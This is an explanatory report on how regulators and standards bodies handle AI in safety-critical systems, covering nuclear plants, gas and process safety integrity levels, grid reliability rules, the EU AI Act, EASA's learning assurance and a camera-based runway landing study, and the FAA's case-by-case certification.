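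Part 53 also lets a plant change its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as demand on the grid, as long as this does not threaten safe operation. The older rules do not allow this. An AI system could be useful for planning output, while conventional controls and the protection system keep the reactor within its limits.

### Which uses exist

The AI uses that these regulators describe at plants are advisory or still under study. None of the regulators describes a trained model performing a safety function in an operating power reactor. In the Fierce Network opinion article *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, analyst Steve Saunders counts four US reactors with AI in live operation. Two belong to Constellation Energy, which he says uses AI to predict maintenance needs, optimise fuel and monitor core temperatures. The other two are a reactor owned by the utility PG&E and Purdue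 University's research reactor. The count includes very different uses of AI. PG&E's best-known tool, for example, searches the plant's documents.

Saunders is right that the US has no rules specific to nuclear AI, but "unregulated" is an overstatement. The NRC's rules on quality and on changes to the plant apply whatever technology an operator chooses. His concern is more justified for advisory systems outside the safety class. Those rules are less strict for such systems, and poor advice can still put extra demands on the reactor's protection, as in the turbine example.

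Office uses of AI are the most common. Flanders' *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists several at the NRC, including meeting summaries, first drafts and help preparing inspections. A later section covers AI in licensing and inspection work.

Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" on its website and in other communications. The agency explains in *Super Intelligence* (2026) that both terms refer to the same technologies, so the new name does not imply that reactors contain more capable systems. Older documents keep the old term, so a thorough search for the NRC's current position has to include both. Searching for "SI" alone works badly because nuclear engineers have long used those letters for safety injection, the emergency system that pumps water into the reactor.

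## Functional safety in power grids, pipelines and process plants

A refinery or gas pipeline usually has no equivalent of the FAA's type certificate. Its operator decides how reliable each safety system must be, buys equipment often certified by private bodies, and has independent assessors check the result. Government inspectors judge this work largely against published standards. The most general of these is IEC 61508, which covers functional safety. The IET, a British engineering institution, defines this in *Artificial intelligence and functional safety* as the part of safety that relates to the correct functioning of electronic safety systems. Electricity grids depend more on rules for the companies and people that run them.

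### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Where gas passes from a high-pressure pipeline into a local network, a regulator lowers the pressure. If the regulator sticks open, the pipes downstream could burst. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 first define the safety function that should prevent this. For example, they might require the system to close the inlet valve within three seconds when the downstream pressure passes 18 bar.

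They then calculate how much the function has to reduce the risk. Suppose the regulator sticks open 0.2 times a year, and a mechanical relief valve that vents the excess gas fails one time in 100. Without the shutdown function, the pipes would burst 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. If the operator will accept a burst no more than once in 100,000 years, the highest acceptable probability that the function fails when needed is:

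10⁻⁵ / (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.005

The engineers look this figure up in the standard's table of safety integrity levels (SILs):

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

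Low demand means the plant needs the function no more than once a year. The last column is for functions that act more often or all the time, such as a burner control that keeps fuel and air in a safe ratio. The strictest figure in that column equals aviation's target for catastrophic failures.

The gas shutdown function falls in SIL 2, but the engineers have to meet the calculated figure as well as the level. SIL 2 spans a factor of ten in the probability of failure on demand, so a function that failed on one demand in 110 would also be SIL 2 but would not be good enough for this station.

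### Building the function and checking it

ISA (2024), a presentation at an event of the International Society of Automation, divides a typical shutdown function into a sensor, a programmable safety controller and a valve. Each can fail in a way that nobody notices until the next test. If such failures occur at a rate λ and technicians test the part at intervals of T hours, the part is out of order for about λT/2 of the time on average. With illustrative failure rates, the sum looks like this:

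| Part | Hidden dangerous failures per hour | All parts tested yearly | Valve tested every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Controller | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Valve | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 | 0.0022 |
| Whole function | | 0.0102 | 0.0036 |

With yearly tests, the function misses its target of 0.005, almost entirely because of the valve. Testing the valve every three months is enough to meet the target. A more sophisticated controller would hardly help, and neither would many proposals to put AI in the controller of a shutdown system.

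The figure of 0.0036 does not account for software errors. IEC 61508 deals with those much as DO-178C does. Its software part lists techniques in tables and rates each one, for each SIL, as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended.

Finally, an independent assessor judges whether the work has achieved functional safety. An independent person may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires an independent organisation.

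### IEC 61511 for process plants

IEC 61508 is written mainly for companies that develop safety equipment. Refineries, chemical plants and gas facilities that build systems from this equipment normally follow IEC 61511, which IEC sells as a set titled *Functional safety* (2026). The standard covers a shutdown function from the first hazard study to its removal from the plant. It requires an assessment before the hazard is present, which for the gas station means before gas first flows. Technicians must test the function throughout its life and control any maintenance bypass that disables it. Operators must also compare the actual number of demands on the function with the number they assumed.

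Plant engineers usually program the controller with simple logic blocks, and IEC 61511 has requirements for these programs. Software in a general-purpose language such as C has to meet IEC 61508 instead. A neural network will normally fall under IEC 61508 too, so an operator cannot avoid its harder requirements by treating the network as part of the plant's configuration.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

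The current edition of the software part dates from 2010. The chip maker Analog Devices, in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the standard's position as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and being neutral at SIL 1. The table entry concerns AI for fault correction, meaning software that tries to work around faults while the system is running. It has little bearing on a frozen network that estimates a pressure, although engineers often repeat it as a general rule. A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" after documenting the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor. The standard's other techniques would still be difficult to apply to the network, because many of them assume that a reviewer can read the design.

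The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to be published in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. National committees finished voting on Part 1 on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The new edition brings AI into the standard's scope and sorts software into three technology classes. The draft scope, published by the British standards body BSI as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, covers Class I in full, but covers Class II only together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it includes only a note that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs the software.

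The draft of the software part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, is less clear. Its scope lists all three classes in a garbled sentence that a reader could take as covering Class III too. The draft also sets requirements for the tools used to develop safety software. On a plain reading, those tools would include the program that trains a model.

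The change is therefore limited. According to IEC's summary, Part 1 clarifies its scope with respect to AI and refers to outside guidance. Developers will have to consult that guidance to learn what evidence a trained model needs.

### Classes of technology and classes of use

The classes come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the AI. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can name the properties the AI needs and find methods that provide enough evidence that it has them. In Class III, no known methods provide enough evidence.

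TR 5469 separately grades how the AI is used. At the gas station, the grades might look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make its decisions automatically | A network that closes the inlet valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to make those decisions | A diagnostic that warns of a sticking valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, with automatic decisions | A tool that writes the controller's program |
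| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A model that sets the station's operating pressure |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A tool that drafts monthly gas-sales reports |

Class I technology can be used at any level under the existing standards. Class II can be used at levels A1 to C if it meets additional requirements suited to the use. Class III has no accepted route at those levels, so it can be used only at level D, where the AI needs no special functional safety requirements because the design keeps it separate from the safety function.

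Level C is easy to overlook. For example, a model that sets the operating pressure might save energy but wear the regulator, so that it sticks open 0.4 times a year instead of 0.2. The shutdown function still fails on 0.36% of demands, but the expected rate of bursts rises from 7 to 14 in a million years, above the limit of 10. The station is no longer safe enough, although its safety system has not changed. The nuclear regulators' turbine example works the same way.

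The scheme is weakest at the border between Classes II and III. A simple formula with coefficients that an engineer can check could be Class I, a small frozen network with two or three numerical inputs could plausibly be Class II, and a large language model that reads free text would probably be Class III. But putting a model in Class II means judging that the available methods are good enough, and developers and assessors are likely to disagree about that.

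TR 5469 offers some help with the evidence. Its contents list, published by Standards Australia, includes an annex on which of IEC 61508's software techniques apply to AI. It also includes a failure modes analysis of offline training, which treats training as a production process in which each step can go wrong.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification and so can set requirements, which a technical report cannot. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April 2026, so that part still had further stages to pass. If the new IEC 61508 appears before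 TS 22440 is finished, it will refer developers of Class II software to a document that has not yet been published.

### Rules for running the grid

The protective relay, which disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second, is the grid's closest equivalent to the gas shutdown function. But a power grid can also fail when every relay works as designed, because the flow from a lost line moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them. Preventing this depends on control room operators, and much of the regulation covers what they and their employers must do.

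On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. Its operators did not realise this for more than an hour, while power lines were failing. The blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. American reliability standards were voluntary at the time. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025) recounts that the Energy Policy Act of 2005 led to mandatory ones. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and oversees their enforcement.

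The standards cover areas such as balancing supply and demand, emergency operations, communications and staff training. NERC also certifies the operators who hold real-time posts, but the software they use does not need a certificate. A FERC notice describes the cybersecurity standards, known as CIP, as "results-based", and they leave the choice of technology to each company. A utility may therefore use AI in its control room without approval of the model, provided it still meets its obligations.

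Grid organisations currently present AI mainly as a help to operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators recommendations at critical moments. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, addressed to the US Department of Energy, also concentrates on the benefits, in this case for reliability. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied AI in network control until mid-2024 as a possible way to reduce data overload and the mental load on operators.

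One such tool, from the industry's research institute EPRI (2026), lets operators ask questions about alarms in plain English and picks out the most urgent ones. Operators still decide what to do, but FirstEnergy's software was also only advisory, and its failure to raise alarms left operators unaware of the danger. An assistant that ranked a vital alarm last could have a similar effect, and the failure would be harder to notice than a crash.

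NERC has not made AI a priority for new security rules. The main changes to standards that NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) proposes concern multi-factor authentication, cloud services and data sent over public telecommunications networks. The cloud changes could affect AI indirectly, since NERC notes that AI is one of the main uses of the cloud in grid operations. Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap* (2026) presents the industry's survey ranking, in which attacks on AI tools came 18th. That ranking concerns deliberate attacks and does not measure how often a model might be wrong without being attacked.

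A model can also change undetected under the existing rules. The CIP-010 standard requires utilities to record the configuration of important systems and control changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can update a model and alter a tool's behaviour without changing that record. This is most likely when the model runs on the vendor's computers. An aircraft manufacturer can avoid this problem by listing the weights file by part number and checksum.

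Opinions differ most about AI agents, which can take actions themselves. An opinion article on the industry site Energy Central argues that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the bulk grid, because nobody can fully audit a large language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it. The article particularly opposes treating agents like staff who have passed the background checks and training that CIP requires. Its argument is strong for language models that control switches, but weaker for a small frozen model that engineers can test densely. A ban covering all monitoring could also rule out useful tools that only advise. The National Academies held a workshop in October 2026, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System*, which may have covered agents.

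The most specific advice across pipelines, plants and grids is voluntary guidance from cybersecurity agencies. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued jointly by nine agencies from seven countries, sorts uses of AI by their distance from the physical equipment. Predictive models typically run close to the equipment, and language models in the business network. Some modern industrial controllers already run small trained models, for instance to detect anomalies or keep equipment in a known safe state. The latter comes close to a safety function. The agencies also warn that false alarms can distract operators and that staff can lose the skill to run equipment manually.

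### The EU AI Act and energy supply

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates some of these uses directly. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This entry does not list oil pipelines or chemical plants.

The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, its recitals narrow this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A trained model that closes the gas station's inlet valve would clearly qualify, while a tool that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand probably would not. The model that sets the station's operating pressure is harder to classify,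 because its failure could endanger people but its purpose is to run the station rather than protect it.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records, and design for human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The start date for these duties has moved since the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed linking that date to the availability of standards, as the next section explains.

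The EU AI Act lets suppliers carry out their own conformity assessment for AI systems covered by the energy entry in Annex III. A different route applies if the AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval under EU law, as some pressure equipment does. Otherwise, a supplier could sign off its own model under the Act even where IEC 61508 would call for an assessor from another organisation.

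## Assurance of the learning process: the European and joint standards

The industrial standards sort trained models by how much evidence is available for them, but give developers little detail on how to build one well. In aviation, EASA has gone further by defining the necessary work, which it calls learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's definition covers all the actions needed to ensure, with sufficient confidence, that developers find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the machine-learning constituent performs as required. For the altitude adviser, the constituent would include the network and the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs.

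The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has built its draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, around the same idea. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the constituent as the point where conventional system development gives way to the learning process. The usual hazard assessment, DO-178C and DO-254 still apply around it.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the aircraft. In two joint projects between 2019 and 2021, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean adapted this to machine learning by extending the V into a W. Developers train a model and check it in the first half of the W, then move it to the aircraft's computer and check it again in the second.

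| Step | Output | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD | Required performance and the range of conditions for the model | Conditions the aircraft will meet but nobody specified |
| Data management | Labelled training, validation and test sets | Missing conditions, wrong labels, overlap between the sets |
| Learning process management | Error measures with targets, candidate types of model, training software | Targets chosen afterwards to suit the results |
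| Training | A chosen model and a record of every training run | A model that memorises its examples or is too simple for the task |
| Verification of the learning process | Results on the test set and an analysis of the worst errors | Poor generalisation and systematic mistakes |
| Model implementation | The model converted for the target hardware | Features of the model that the hardware cannot reproduce |
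| Verification of the embedded model | Accuracy, timing and memory use on the target hardware | Accuracy lost in conversion, or answers that arrive too late |
| Independent check of data and learning | A review of how the team used its data | Test data used in training, or an ODD that leaves out real conditions |
| Return to system tests | Results against the original requirements | A model that meets its own targets but not the system's needs |

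Developers use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to choose between candidates. If they compare 50 candidates, the best one's validation score will be partly due to luck, so they need a test set that they didn't use to make the choice. Ideally, a separate team builds it from the written requirements, which also shows whether the two teams understand the ODD the same way. Developers may collect more data if training goes badly, but if they keep changing the model in response to its test results, the test set becomes another validation set.

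### A worked example: finding the runway

Daedalean's Visual Landing System guides a light aircraft towards a runway, using a camera as its only external sensor. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes how Daedalean took the system through the W-shaped process in a year-long project with the FAA. The evidence comes mainly from the system's developers, although FAA staff watched the flight tests.

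One network finds the runway in a 12-megapixel image. A second network receives a 128×128-pixel crop around it and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape and position in the image. Conventional software combines these with the runway's width from a database to calculate where the aircraft is. It then smooths the results over successive images.

The system is for daytime approaches to marked, hard-surface runways under these conditions:

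- between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway, and between 100 and 2,300 feet above the ground
- an approach angle between 2.5 and 8 degrees, and no more than 5 degrees to either side of the centreline
- visibility of at least 4 km, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon

EASA calls this list the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system. The ODD belongs to the machine-learning constituent and has to be more detailed, because developers use it to select data. Balduzzi and colleagues also set limits on the image itself, such as a brightness between 30 and 140 on the system's scale. A program can check this brightness limit in every image, although a pilot could not judge it by looking out of the window.

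The developers used more than 200,000 labelled photographs from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus over 30,000 synthetic images. Labelling a photograph takes a trained person about 20 seconds, or roughly 1,100 hours for the full set of photographs. A separate team did the labelling, and the developers could accept or reject a batch after inspecting a sample but could not correct individual labels. The company stored each data set with a checksum and a record of its source files, so any later change to the labels would be detectable.

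The 200,000 images are less varied than their number suggests. The camera takes six images a second and an approach lasts about 90 seconds, so they represent only about 370 approaches. When the developers divided three measures of the aircraft's position into ten ranges each, about 700 of the 1,000 resulting combinations contained data. Many of the empty combinations were dangerous to fly. The developers also found too few images of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres.

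They illustrate training with four attempts at the network that finds the runway. The first memorised its training examples. The second, a simpler model trained on more varied images, did not fit them well enough. The third came closer to the target but began to memorise again. The fourth reached the target, with similar errors on the training and validation sets.

### How large the errors were

For the second network, the developers tracked the median error and the 95th percentile, the error that only one image in 20 exceeds. The network also estimates its own uncertainty as a standard deviation. If those estimates are right, about 68% of errors should be smaller than one standard deviation. This table gives the results for one of the six numbers, which fixes the position of the runway's near end in the image:

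| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Errors within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images held back from training approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Separate approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Separate approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Separate approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

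The median error on new runways was about 11 times the error on the random images. The random images understated the error because many of them were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. On the new runways, the network was also far too confident, which is dangerous because the smoothing software gives more weight to estimates with low uncertainty. These figures come from partway through training, but the later error analysis found the same weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the model had memorised some aspects of the runways it was trained on.

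Most of the worst individual errors involved runways that were very distant or very close. In one example, the network was right and the human label was wrong.

In this study, the developers skipped an important step, preparing a separate test set, because the system was still being designed and the work would have been expensive. They tested the system on the validation images instead, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They estimated that collecting a million new images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that labelling them would then take 20 people about six weeks.

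### Recognising an unfamiliar image

A network will output six numbers whether a picture shows a runway or a car park. Daedalean therefore trained four copies of the second network from different random starting parameters. The system should reject an image if the copies disagree or if their estimated uncertainty is high.

The developers tested this check on image crops that the first network had wrongly identified as runways. At the chosen threshold, they reported a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 96.4%. The report is ambiguous about what the two figures count, but the way they change with the threshold suggests they describe accepted images. On that reading, the check accepted 96.4% of the real runway images, and 98.6% of the images it accepted were real. The 98.6% figure depends on the mix of real and false images in the test, so it cannot be used to predict how often a false runway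 would get through in flight. The test also covered only one kind of unfamiliar image and did not show how the check would handle snow or a dirty lens.

### The flight tests

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 flew 18 approaches in Florida over two flights. On the first approach, to a runway in the training data, guidance began about 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. The developers' most accurate reference was GPS, to which they assigned an uncertainty of 10 metres.

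One runway at Vero Beach was new to the networks. The system worked well on two of the four approaches to it. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first, and the system failed to lock on to the right one. It detected that its uncertainty was too high and gave no guidance. The system performed well on all three approaches to another runway there that was also new to the networks, despite severe glare. Between airports, it briefly misidentified a river with two bridges as a runway.

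The system sometimes lost track of the runway for a few seconds during sharp turns, because the prototype computer could search for it only every 1.4 seconds. FAA pilots also noted that in the evening they could see a runway that the system did not detect.

The flights show that the system can work on some runways it has never seen, but 18 approaches with these failures are weak support for AVweb's (2022) summary of the results as "robust performance". The flights provide little evidence about the check for unfamiliar images, which was unfinished and switched off. They also did not test the conversion to certifiable hardware, because the aircraft carried a development computer with an ordinary graphics processor.

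### Explanations and recordings

In its concept paper for machine learning, EASA asks for explanations suited to different people, dealing separately with what pilots need during a flight and what engineers, authorities and investigators need before or after it. A pilot might need to know how confident the system is, while an investigator might need to reconstruct why it gave a particular answer.

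Daedalean's engineers tested which parts of the image the second network relied on by blurring small squares and measuring how much the calculated position changed. The network responded mainly to the runway's edges and corners and to the horizon. Blurring the whole runway nearly always increased errors much more than blurring the background. This is useful evidence that the network had not learned to recognise an airport by a nearby building, though the engineers acknowledge that it does not prove the network will work elsewhere.

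The pilot's display overlays the network's estimated runway outline on the camera image, so the pilot can see whether it fits. This explains the network's output well but covers only part of the system. On one approach, the database gave a slightly wrong runway width, and the system underestimated the aircraft's distance and height. The outline does not depend on the database width, so it would have looked right.

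EASA expects applicants to provide a way to record and retrieve the operating data needed to explain, after an event, what the system did. This can take a lot of storage. At one byte per pixel, Daedalean's camera produces about 74 megabytes a second, or 266 gigabytes an hour. If the designers keep only the network's outputs, investigators will not have the images it processed.

### Levels of AI and levels of rigour

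EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. EASA (2026) gave the current version in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific:

| AI level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions | Sorting recorded flight data |
| 1 | Assists a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | The altitude adviser |
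| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | A landing system that flies the approach while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | An aircraft that lands itself with nobody on board |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, but a change in one often changes the other. In Daedalean's hazard assessment, landing guidance needed level C when it only advised a pilot. The same function needed level A for fully autonomous landing, because an undetected error could cause the aircraft to fly into the ground.

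The first issue of the draft joint standard applies only up to level C, so it could cover the advisory version but not the autonomous one. It is also limited to supervised learning, in which developers train the model on examples with known answers, and the model must be frozen before it enters service. EASA similarly does not expect, for now, to accept machine-learning constituents that contain level A or B items. Designers also may not lower the assurance level of items inside a constituent by pointing to independent parts elsewhere in the system.

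SAE International and EUROCAE describe the limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. That is sensible for camera systems like Daedalean's, but harder to justify for a network with a few numerical inputs, which Cofer thought might qualify even at level A.

### Where the drafts stand

None of the new European material is yet binding on applicants. This was the position in early December 2026:

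| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning at AI Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Published 10 November 2025 for a three-month consultation |
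| Second proposal | Applies those specifications to particular areas of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development of supervised, frozen models up to level C | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

A concept paper gives applicants early notice of what EASA is likely to expect. The agency can also cite it in the written record of an individual certification project, which gives it some practical force before any rule exists. EASA (2026) describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards instead of labelled answers. Symbolic AI works from explicit rules and facts, so a reviewer can read its reasoning more easily than a table of weights.

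NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, is the first step towards actual rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (AIN, 2025) quotes the proposal's aim of preparing for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. The proposal contains detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, calls the requirements technology-independent and mentions transparency, human oversight and safety throughout the life cycle.

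Because these specifications are general, a second proposal must connect them to the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the first proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work for the Asian and Pacific authorities included the first proposal but not the second.

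The joint standard has been delayed repeatedly. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. By August 2025, the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. According to the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the standard is now due six months before the supporting information, the use cases and a study of reinforcement learning, which are scheduled for June 2027. The first applicants may therefore have to use the standard without its worked examples during those six months. They will also need an authority to accept it as a means of compliance, as EASA did for DO-178C.

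### Article 108 and the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act applies its high-risk duties directly to energy supply but only indirectly to aircraft. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety regulation so that, when the Commission makes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

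EASA's task is to turn these requirements into aviation rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, puts the response to the Act first among its objectives. EASA also wants NPA 2025-07 to provide a framework that it can later extend to areas of aviation outside Article 108. This approach should spare an aircraft manufacturer two separate approval systems for the same model.

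The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, mainly changes the timetable. The duties on high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system, but the standards explaining how to meet them were late. The Commission therefore proposed to start the duties once standards or other support became available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including energy supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

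The delay matters less for aircraft, because their manufacturers will have to follow the aviation rules that EASA is still drafting. The proposal would still make one practical change for them by extending the Act's provisions on real-world testing to AI in a group of products that includes aircraft.

### Does a good process produce a good model?

Critics object that a developer could complete every step of the W and still produce a bad model. The FAA shares this concern (see the next section). A developer could also complete every step of DO-178C and produce bad software, but reviewers can check the code as well as the process.

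EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. It also requires evidence about the model itself, including its performance, generalisation and robustness within the ODD. It adds human oversight and in-service monitoring because it does not expect development to remove every error.

The joint committee also describes its approach as performance-based and says that a deployed model is either correct and qualified, or incorrect and not qualified. For a model that is expected to make some errors, "correct" can only mean that it stays within an agreed error rate. Somebody must still decide what rate is safe, because the learning process cannot determine it.

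The runway study partly supports EASA's answer. The process did not prevent the model from memorising runways, but it exposed the problem before anyone relied on the system. It exposed the problem because the developers chose to hold back whole runways. If they had held back only random images, they would have followed the same steps and reported a median error of 1.6 pixels instead of 17.3.

The value of learning assurance therefore depends on choices the list of steps leaves open, such as how to divide the data and how much of the ODD to cover. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the methods or tools for meeting them. EASA's research project MLEAP has studied such methods, but for now each applicant must propose its own and persuade the authority that they are good enough.

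## Approval one application at a time: the American approach

EASA chose to write guidance before approving its first AI products. The FAA already accepts applications, settles the unusual questions in each one with the applicant, and plans to generalise once it has seen enough cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach top-down and the American one bottom-up.

### Keeping the rules, changing the evidence

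The FAA's 2024 roadmap lists seven principles. The agency intends to work within existing aviation rules unless they prove inadequate, to introduce AI in small steps, to gain experience where the risk is low, and to use industry standards where they fit. It also confines itself to safety, treats AI as a tool rather than a person, and deals with frozen models separately from models that learn in service.

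Risk can be low because the function matters little, as with the altitude adviser, or because the aircraft endangers few people. For a small drone, the FAA says level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, such a system would normally need level A. Developers can therefore try a safety-critical function on a drone long before anyone proposes it for passenger aircraft.

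The FAA expects to apply its existing rules for aircraft systems to neural networks unchanged, because the traceability problem lies in the methods of showing compliance. The rules themselves mostly set results: equipment must do its job, and its failures must not create unacceptable hazards. Keeping them is therefore compatible with the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, which warns that assurance of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, argues that AI should not face higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk. The FAA's approach is consistent with that, although an applicant may have to produce quite different evidence to show the same level of safety.

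The FAA and the applicant agree on that evidence in an issue paper, which describes a question that existing guidance does not cover, records each side's position, and stays open until they reach a conclusion. For a trained model, the question is usually about the means of compliance. After several similar cases, the FAA can publish a certification position paper that any applicant may cite. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) has examples from other fields. For instance, a company that mounts an antenna on a fast or pressurised aeroplane can cite a position paper on vibration instead of negotiating its own issue paper.

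AI has not reached that stage. Under the roadmap, two draft policy documents were due at the end of 2024, one a request that applicants disclose any use of AI early and the other a list of points for them to discuss with the FAA. Position papers on particular uses were to follow in the first quarter of 2026. The issues list came out on 30 March 2026, a day before that quarter ended. It still classes AI as an emerging issue that may need an issue paper, and its entry cites no position paper. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject on 28 September. The agency may have shared the drafts planned for 2024 in other ways, but a new applicant should still expect to negotiate.

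Research has moved faster than policy. *AI Verification Tools* (Agogino, 2025), presented at an FAA meeting on the roadmap in August 2025, summarised NASA's work on the problems the FAA faces. The FAA has since published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a project that ran from 2021 to 2024. The report recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, a larger change than the FAA expected for frozen models in its roadmap.

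Working case by case keeps the requirements close to real products, but it is slow, and other companies learn little from it because issue papers are not normally public. The same complaint arises outside AI. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. The bill, still before Congress in August 2026, is mainly meant to speed up approval of air taxis and similar aircraft. The House text also calls for stable policy and for using industry standards as much as possible, both of which would help applicants with trained models.

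### The Recommended Cruise Level function

The altitude adviser is similar to a real system, Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilots. Conventional software can calculate this altitude, but it needs a lot of computing power. Collins replaced it with a compact neural network, which needs only a short, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. In its roadmap, the FAA lists three kinds of use it wants to study: fast substitutes like this one for equations that take too long to solve in flight, recognising features in an image, and perceiving the surroundings.

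Collins also chose the function to test the route to certification. Evans quotes Kyle Ford, the company's technical fellow, as saying that this was the goal and that the function "wasn't a new capability". The work with the FAA took more than a year. The function was rated level D for the same reason as the altitude adviser, which let Collins and the FAA work on the unfamiliar evidence without much risk to anyone on board.

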